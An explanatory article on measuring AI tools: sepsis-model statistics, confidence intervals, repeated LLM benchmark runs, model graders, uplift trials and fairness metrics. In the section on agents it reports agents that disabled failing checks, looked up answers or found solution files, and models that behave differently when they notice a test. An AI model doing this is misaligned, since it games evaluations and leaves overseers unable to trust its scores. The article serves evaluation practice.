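Measuring how well a tool detects a rare condition requires a large test set. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, a test on 500 patients includes about ten cases. A tool that catches nine of them has a sensitivity of 90%, and one more miss would make it 80%. A test on 10,000 patients includes about 200 cases, enough for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

It then writes down its acceptance limits, including separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, because a tool that flags everyone would miss no cases. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes a stricter version called preregistration as best practice in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators agree on the experiments and even a draft of the report before they get access to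 the model.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose the sepsis tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning that it gives no alert for 90% of patients without sepsis. Of 10,000 patients, 200 develop sepsis and 9,800 do not.

- True alarms: 200 × 0.90 = 180
- False alarms: 9,800 × 0.10 = 980
- Share of alarms that are right: 180 / (180 + 980) = 16%

The tool classifies 90% of patients correctly, but software that never raised an alarm would score 98%, because only 2% of patients have sepsis. Perfect sensitivity would increase the share of alarms that are correct only to 17%. Raising specificity to 98% would increase it to 48%, because that would reduce false alarms among patients without sepsis, who are nearly all of the patients.

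Most such tools give each patient a score, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which staff get an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. To compare tools without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect.

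Suppose three patients with sepsis score 80, 60 and 30, and four without it score 70, 40, 20 and 10. There are 12 ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 9 of these pairs (four for the patient who scored 80, three for 60 and two for 30), so the AUC is 9 / 12 = 0.75.

The AUC does not depend on how common the condition is, so a tool can have a high AUC even if most of its alarms are false. But it does depend on which patients are in the test. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 across all visits under the definition of sepsis their model was trained on, but 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and those patients are probably easier to tell apart from people with sepsis.

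Ranking patients correctly is also different from getting their risk right. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% develop the condition. Halving every prediction would ruin the calibration and leave the AUC unchanged. One common summary sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of patients in group × |observed rate − average predicted risk|)

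If 80% of patients have an average predicted risk of 5% and an observed rate of 3%, and the other 20% have a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 25%, the calibration error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6 percentage points. A low error is easy to achieve for a rare condition. A model that gave everyone the average risk would have no calibration error, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

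### How much of a score could be luck

Suppose the hospital's chatbot recommends the right level of care on 85% of 500 independent questions. If p is the score and n the number of questions, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 0.016

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 82% to 88%. If the hospital repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the chatbot's true rate. The lower end is 81.9%, so the result does not reliably show that the chatbot meets an acceptance limit of 82%. If the chatbot's true rate is 85%, the hospital would need about 1,100 questions to have a four-in-five chance of getting an interval entirely above 82%. Calculating the required number of questions in advance is called power analysis.

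The formula is unreliable for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a tool catches nine of the ten cases in a test set, the formula gives an interval of 71% to 109%. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, gives 60% to 98%.

It also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 500 questions are really 100 patient stories with five questions each, a chatbot that misunderstands one story may get all five wrong. With m questions per story and a correlation of ρ between answers about the same story, the test is worth only

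n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With ρ = 0.3, that is 500 / 2.2, or 227, and the interval widens to between 80% and 90%. Dutta and colleagues had a similar problem with patients who visited more than once, and widened their intervals to allow for it.

When two systems answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is much more precise than comparing their two scores. Suppose a second chatbot scores 82%. Treated as separate samples, the two scores differ by 3 points with a margin of 4.6, so the difference could easily be luck. But suppose that on 455 questions both chatbots were right or both were wrong, on 30 only the first was right, and on 15 only the second was. The standard error of the difference is then

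√(30 + 15 − (30 − 15)² / 500) / 500 = 0.013

and the margin is 2.6 points. The first chatbot is probably better, by somewhere between 0.4 and 5.6 points.

Many evaluators of language models skip these basic statistical methods. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), they mostly report average scores without a margin of error and treat the highest-scoring model as the best.

### The Epic sepsis model

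Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* adds that the model caught only 33% of patients with sepsis, that 12% of its alarms were right, and that it was less accurate than earlier reports had suggested. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covered external tests of several Epic models, including this one, and found that their AUCs varied widely and were lower than Epic had reported.

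Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Another likely cause, according to Wong and colleagues, is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so some correct alarms would have come too late to help.

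In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 visits to four health systems that had each retrained it. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
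| Share of tested visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alarms per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

This time the outside results broadly matched the developer's. The second version also outperformed the first at every site. The first version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital could not have predicted its own result from another hospital's. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower share of correct flags than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases.

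The last row of the table looks worse than the one above it because it counts alarms instead of visits. Epic's model rescores every patient every 15 minutes, so one visit can produce dozens of predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays both ways. The AUC was 0.86 when each stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. There were 6 false alarms for each true one by the first method and 24 by the second.

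Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting patient stays makes the model look better than it is. For a patient with sepsis, the method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. Most patients without sepsis go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. When the researchers simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after it sounded, a common way to reduce the burden on staff, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suspect that muting after early false alarms blocked later, useful ones.

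They tested the general version of the model, without retraining, in a single health system. Dutta and colleagues retrained theirs and found an AUC of 0.84 for predicting sepsis within eight hours. Retraining may therefore help a great deal, though the two teams also calculated the AUC differently.

Wong and Dutta both checked whether the second version adds anything to what doctors already know, a check on which the hospital's triage tool did poorly. Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, any of which suggests that they suspect sepsis. The AUC dropped by no more than 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they used antibiotics or cultures as the cut-off under the same definition of sepsis, but a drop from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the lactate test. The model seems to detect sepsis before doctors suspect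 it some of the time, and how often probably depends on how quickly the local doctors order tests.

### Testing language models more than once

Unlike a sepsis model, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same data, a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Its test score also depends on the prompt, the settings and the company that hosts it. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on testing language models, called AI 800-2, and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three stages, which are choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's own guidance, which builds on the draft, advises evaluators to record the model version, host, prompts and settings, and to keep every answer,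 because otherwise nobody can interpret or repeat the test.

NIST's companion report from February, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. The two can have the same estimate but different margins of error.

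Suppose the chatbot always answers 400 of the hospital's 500 questions correctly, and answers each of the other 100 correctly a quarter of the time. Its average is 85%. The variance of its answers, 0.1275, splits into 0.09 from differences between questions and 0.0375 from inconsistency on the same question. If it answers each question k times, then

- standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(0.0375 / 500k)
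- standard error of generalised accuracy = √(0.09 / 500 + 0.0375 / 500k)

| 95% margin | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±1.7 points | ±0.8 points |
| Generalised accuracy | ±3.1 points | ±2.7 points |

Running the test five times makes the hospital much surer about performance on these 500 questions, but only slightly surer about performance on the questions its patients will ask. It needs more test questions to be surer about the latter. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a related distinction between the spread of scores across runs and a confidence interval. An evaluator who reports the spread as if it were a confidence interval will usually look too certain.

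NIST also tried a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. The method often gives narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions. It can also show how models fail. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. They tended to get the same table questions right or wrong on every run, but were less consistent on the fallacy questions.

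Researchers at Princeton think this difference is worth measuring separately. An agent's owner can keep it away from tasks it always fails, but can't plan around failures that change from run to run. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they report on 14 models from early 2024 to late 2025, each run five times on every task. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and how well the models predicted their own failures barely improved. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of a setting that evaluators trade off against cost. That seems right for agents that act unsupervised, but for a first comparison of two chatbots, the money would be better spent on extra questions.

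### Using one model to grade another

Doctors can't grade tens of thousands of chatbot replies, so evaluators often have a second language model grade them using a scoring guide. The resulting measurement may be precise but measure the wrong thing. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), running statistical tests on a model's raw grades is the most dangerous of the common statistical choices in AI evaluation.

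Suppose the grading model passes 75.5% of 10,000 replies. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.8 points. Doctors then grade a random 200 of those replies and pass 140, or 70%. The model passed 18 that the doctors failed and failed 7 that the doctors passed, so on this sample it overstated the pass rate by 11 / 200, or 5.5 points. Grading more replies with the model would shrink the margin of error but would not correct this overstatement.

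The International Network recommends checking the grader against people in this way, and mentions a technique called prediction-powered inference for combining the two sets of grades. In the technique's simplest form, the hospital subtracts the grader's average error of 5.5 points from the grader's overall result of 75.5%, which gives 70%. The margin, which now includes the uncertainty about that error, is about 5 points, compared with 6 points for the doctors' 200 grades alone. Adding the 10,000 machine grades narrows the margin roughly as much as adding 130 more grades from doctors would, and a more accurate grader would narrow it further.

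The hospital should repeat the check for each chatbot it tests, because a grader may score one writing style more leniently than another. It should also use a simple rule instead of a model wherever a rule can grade the answer. For example, a program can check whether a reply contains the hospital's emergency number, and it will apply the same test every time.

### Agents and long tasks

Small error rates matter more when a system has to get many steps right. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To finish 50 steps 90% of the time, it would need 99.8% per step.

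Agents often correct their own mistakes, and an early mistake can make later ones more likely. Multiplying scores for single steps accounts for neither effect, so evaluators should test whole tasks instead.

The rule for scoring repeated attempts also needs care. If an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time, but on all five only 17% of the time. A developer looking for software bugs may need only one success, but a hospital that lets an agent book appointments needs consistent success and should check which figure the vendor is advertising.

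Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. The International Network lists agents that searched for the answers online, disabled checks their work was failing, or found solution files in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it and read the records of what the agent did, starting with any results that look odd. Some models also behave differently when they notice signs of a test, which makes any test score weaker evidence about real use. A model may notice these signs without mentioning them.

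### Leaked questions and NIST's unreleased data

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in models' training data. Suppose a chatbot would normally answer 80% of the hospital's 500 questions correctly, but it saw 100 of them during training and gets all of those right. It will score 84%. A confidence interval won't reveal the problem, because it is calculated as if the chatbot treated old and new questions alike.

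Evaluators can cause the same damage themselves by adjusting a system on the questions they later use to score it. If the hospital tried 20 prompts that each had a true rate of 82%, and their errors were unrelated, the best would score about 85% by luck. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best out of a model. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside a handful of questions for exploration, using 70% to 80% of the rest for adjustments, and keeping 20% to 30% unseen for the final score. A hospital with 500 questions would then base its final score on as few as 100, with a margin of about 7 points, so it might prefer to use fewer questions for adjustments and keep more for the final score.

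In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that keeps its test data secret, the AI Technology Evaluation. Organisations can submit a dataset and a task, or a model for testing, and NIST runs the models in a closed environment. Every model faces the same data and metrics, and NIST (2026) promises to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all based on images:

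| Test | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety emergencies | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The last metric gives each kind of error its own weight, so that missing a fire can count for more than a false alarm. NIST began with results from a single example model and scheduled the evaluation period to start in August. It wants to eventually have hundreds of tests. For now, NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

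Keeping test data secret makes leaks less likely, but it stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the answers. The Princeton researchers found that a public customer service benchmark marked some correct solutions as wrong, which made confident agents look overconfident. When they dropped the faulty tasks, nearly all the agents appeared better at predicting their own failures. When the data is secret, the organisation that holds it has to do this checking itself.

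A hospital could not rely on NIST's three tests anyway, since none of them involves a patient asking for advice. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) describes a draft method, published in August, for organisations that need to build their own assessments. The hospital could write its questions from recent phone calls, with the patients' details removed, and keep them off the internet. But if the chatbot runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor receives the questions during the test. The contract should forbid the vendor from training on them, and the hospital should write new questions before it tests the next version.

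## Trials that measure what people achieve with AI

A chatbot that answers 85% of the doctors' test questions correctly could guide far fewer than 85% of real patients to the right level of care, because patients leave out symptoms and misread replies. It could also make no difference if most patients would have chosen correctly without it.

To find out, the hospital has to measure what patients do. The difference that AI access makes to what people achieve is called uplift, even though it can be negative. Researchers usually estimate it with a randomised controlled trial. Organisations use the term in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to help for people with harmful aims, and OpenAI, which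 rarely uses the term, applies it to gains from one model version to the next.

### How a trial estimates uplift

Suppose the hospital recruits 400 adults, gives each a written description of an illness, and asks where they would seek care. A computer picks half at random to use the chatbot. The others form the control group and use whatever they normally use at home, such as a search engine. If people chose their own group, those who picked the chatbot might be younger or better educated, and the hospital could mistake the effect of age or education for an effect of the chatbot. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and the confidence interval allows for those.

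In the chatbot group, 110 of 200 people (55%) choose the right level of care, compared with 90 of 200 (45%) in the control group.

- Uplift: 55% − 45% = 10 percentage points
- Standard error: √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) = 0.050
- 95% confidence interval: 10 ± 9.8, or 0.2 to 19.8 points

The chatbot probably helps, but the hospital can't tell whether it helps a lot or hardly at all. The calculation should include people who were given the chatbot but never opened it. People who give up on a chatbot probably differ from those who persist, so leaving them out would undo the benefit of random assignment.

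The hospital could have worked out beforehand how many people it needed. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates it expects in the two groups, it has a four-in-five chance of getting an interval that excludes zero with

people per group = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Success rate without chatbot | Success rate with chatbot | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 65% | 93 |
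| 45% | 55% | 388 |
| 45% | 50% | 1,560 |

Many trials are too small to detect anything but a large effect. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 people in two equal groups and success rates near 50% has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about 26 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. *Principles and Guidelines* would lower the significance threshold for new causal claims from the usual 0.05 to 0.005, which would require about 70% more people.

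### Medical chatbots and the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues describe a trial much like the hospital's, led by the University of Oxford. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method.

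On average, the three models without a human user named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Participants often gave the models incomplete information, and when a model did suggest the right condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The Oxford team also found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures, which suggests that a second language model would be a poor substitute for human participants.

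The participants were healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms, and people in real pain may describe their own symptoms better or worse. All three models date from 2024, so the trial can't show how patients would do with a current model, which may be better at asking for missing details. A hospital considering a current model would still need to test it with people, because in this trial the models' scores when tested alone were a poor guide to how well people did with them.

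### Experienced software developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether AI tools speed up programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomised tasks instead of people. Each developer listed real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each one. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers affected the comparison much less and a small group could give a usable estimate.

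The researchers defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

They found S = 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes took about 119 with AI allowed. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

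Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. They also warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that with AI allowed, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants said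 they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

The second problem can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on 70 of them and 80% on the other 30. The true average saving is 31%. If the developer submits only the first 70, the measured saving will be 10%, and adding more tasks selected the same way won't correct the error. Random assignment won't correct it either, because it makes the two conditions comparable only for the tasks that were submitted.

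Surveys are easier to run than trials, but they produce much larger estimates. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents thought AI tools made them three times as fast, at the median, and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

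The 19% slowdown is no longer good evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed, even for the same people on the same projects. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than its first trial found, but it can't say by how much. The gap between what developers believed and what the researchers measured is more likely to still matter, because it concerns how people judge their own work.

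### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help inexperienced people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. Leading models already outperform experts on some written biology tests, but those tests don't show whether a beginner can do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols.

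The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which at the start of the trial included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

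The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

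Other measures suggested some benefit. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across four tasks, more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

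Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Novices gained much more in a trial done on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with the models was about three and a half times as high as without them. Models can directly supply text for a written answer, whereas a person in a laboratory still has to handle the cells. The two trials also used different tasks and participants, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of physical work.

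Hong and colleagues' result can't support the claim that current AI models pose little biological risk, though people who want to argue this sometimes find it useful. The study covered models from mid-2025 and beginners with four hours of training in using them. The researchers say the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### Problems particular to AI trials

In a drug trial, the control group usually can't get the drug. In an AI trial, participants may have a chatbot on their phones. If AI helps everyone who uses it equally, then

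measured effect = true effect × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

If the hospital's chatbot has a true effect of 10 points, but only 90% of the chatbot group use it and 30% of the control group use something equally good, the measured effect will average 6 points. The hospital would need nearly three times as many people to detect the effect as it would if everyone kept to their assigned group. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and on the laboratory network, and four of the 76 people in that group admitted to occasional use. Becker and colleagues let developers use search engines in both conditions, even though some search engines use AI.

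Blocking the control group from using AI may also set up the wrong comparison. If most patients already ask a free chatbot about their symptoms, the hospital needs to know whether its own chatbot works better than the free one, and a trial whose control group has no AI can't show that.

The choice of outcome can make AI look better than it is. Becker and colleagues describe earlier studies of programmers that found gains of 14% to 51% in lines of code, code submissions or similar counts. AI can raise these counts by writing longer code or by leading people to split one piece of work into several. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. But in the second experiment, some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, and completion time doesn't measure quality. A hospital that graded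 patients' written explanations would have a similar problem, because patients could copy the chatbot's text without understanding it. The hospital should instead grade the level of care patients choose, and perhaps ask them to repeat the plan a day later without the chatbot.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026. GPT-5 came out during the trial, and they gave it to the AI group straight away, so participants used different models in different weeks. Keeping one version throughout makes it clear what the trial tested, but that version is more likely to be out of date by the end. One version is usually better for a hospital trial, because the hospital can require the vendor to supply that version after launch and can repeat part of the trial before an upgrade.

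Finally, participants may not resemble the people who will use the system. Most of the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed recruited whoever was easy to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct contact. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates. Results also depend on participants' skill with AI, which changes with practice, so a trial of beginners can become outdated even if the model stays the same. The hospital should recruit from its own waiting rooms, including older patients and those who speak little English, who are probably the least likely to answer an online advertisement.

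### NIST's draft on uplift and its ARIA programme

On 24 November 2026, NIST released a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), where SI is the US government's new name for AI. NIST will accept public comments until 22 February 2027, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft fits a request in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. In March, NIST presented its advisory committee with tasks from that plan, including measuring how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks in particular fields. A final version could be useful simply by getting organisations to mean the same thing by "uplift". Until then, the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines* are a reasonable checklist for planning a trial.

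NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which began in 2024, examines the same application in three ways. Model testing checks whether the application does what its developer claims, red teamers try to make it break its rules, and field testers use it as ordinary people would. The pilot used three low-stakes tasks: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and giving travel advice.

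For the hospital's chatbot, model testing would use the doctors' 500 questions. Red teamers might try to get the chatbot to reassure someone with chest pain. Patients would bring their own questions to the field test. Using all three methods on one product helps locate a fault. If the chatbot does well on the doctors' questions but badly with patients, the problem is probably in the conversation, and more medical training data won't fix it. However, a field test measures uplift only if it also includes similar people who don't have the application.

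### When a trial is worth the cost

Trials are expensive. METR's first one took about 490 hours of work, so at $150 an hour, paying the developers alone would have cost about $74,000. Hong and colleagues' participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. Benchmarks and red teaming are cheaper and take days or weeks, and they can rule out a bad product before any patient sees it. But Paskov and colleagues note that benchmarks often leave out how people interact with a system, and that red teaming usually lacks the controls needed to estimate an effect.

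Some researchers doubt that large trials are the right goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for them because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. This is persuasive for early research, and Hong and colleagues learned more from their step-by-step records than from their main outcome. The argument is less persuasive for a hospital deciding whether to launch its chatbot, because ten detailed case studies would not show whether patients would be better off.

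An organisation needs a trial when the result depends on how people use the system's output, when the decision depends on how much the system helps them, and when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. The hospital meets all three conditions if it wants to cut the number of nurses on its phone line because the chatbot will handle some of the calls. It doesn't need a trial to choose between two vendors' chatbots for a shortlist, or to reject one that gives dangerous advice in the doctors' test. A spam filter that works without anyone's help doesn't need one either, since its error rates already describe most of what it does.

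Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested phased rollouts, in which some people get a system before others. This can make a trial much cheaper. Once the chatbot has passed the cheaper tests, the hospital could offer it to a random half of the people who call its phone line, while keeping the nurses available to everyone. It could then use its existing records to check who later arrived at the emergency department with a problem that the chatbot or the nurses had missed. With 100 callers a day, each group would have 1,560 people after about a month. Missed emergencies are rare, so the hospital would need a longer trial to learn whether the chatbot makes them more common.

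## Fairness metrics and the conflicts between them

An AI tool can help people on average and still work much worse for one group than for another. Disaggregated evaluation will reveal the difference, but the evaluator first has to decide which metrics should be equal across groups. Researchers have proposed several criteria that all seem reasonable, and in most real settings no tool can satisfy all of them at once.

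Hiring illustrates the problem well, partly because US employment guidance has used one of these metrics since 1978. Suppose an employer uses a tool to shortlist applicants for interviews. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with 500 qualified in group A and 200 in group B. To test the tool, the employer interviews everyone and compares the results with the shortlist.

| | Group A | Group B |
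|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified but rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 400 | 760 |

A false negative here is a qualified person who gets no interview, and a false positive is an unqualified person who gets one.

### What each metric requires

Four common metrics compare shares that the employer can calculate from these counts. In the formulas, P means "the share of" and the vertical bar means "among".

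| Metric | What must be equal in both groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(shortlisted) | 50% | 20% |
| Equal opportunity | P(shortlisted \| qualified) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | P(shortlisted \| qualified) and P(shortlisted \| unqualified) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% |
| Predictive parity | P(qualified \| shortlisted) | 80% | 80% |

The tool meets equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails the other two. Whether that makes it fair depends on what may justify interviewing one person and not another. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) calls such a justification a morally decisive factor, as opposed to morally arbitrary factors such as race. People who prefer different metrics usually agree that group membership is arbitrary but disagree about what is decisive.

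Under demographic parity, also called statistical parity, an employer interviews the same share of each group, whatever the records show about qualifications. It suits someone who believes the groups are equally capable, distrusts the employer's idea of "qualified", or wants a police force that reflects its city's population. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it suitable for jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

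The impact ratio expresses the same idea as a single number:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate = 20% / 50% = 0.40

Demographic parity means an impact ratio of 1. A tool that shortlisted every qualified applicant and nobody else would choose 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, so its impact ratio would also be 0.40. The employer could raise the ratio to 1 by choosing 500 people from group B at random, but that would leave out half of the group's qualified applicants.

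Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of an interview whichever group they belong to. A qualified applicant would probably choose this metric. It places no limit on how the tool treats unqualified people, who are four times as likely to get an interview if they belong to group A. Equalised odds also requires unqualified people to have the same chance across groups. This added requirement matters most where a false positive does serious harm, as when a court detains someone who would not have reoffended.

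The manager who conducts the interviews may care more about predictive parity, which requires that shortlisted candidates from both groups be equally likely to be qualified. If precision were 80% in group A and 50% in group B, the manager would learn to doubt group B's candidates, including the qualified ones.

Calibration within groups extends this idea to tools that give each person a probability:

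P(qualified | score = s, group) = s, for every score s and both groups

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that without calibration, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Predictive parity doesn't guarantee calibration. For example, a tool can satisfy predictive parity even if 20% of the people it rejects from group A are qualified, compared with 5% in group B, so that a rejection means different things in the two groups.

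Other definitions compare individuals. Under individual fairness, similar people should get similar scores:

|score of i − score of j| ≤ L × d(i, j)

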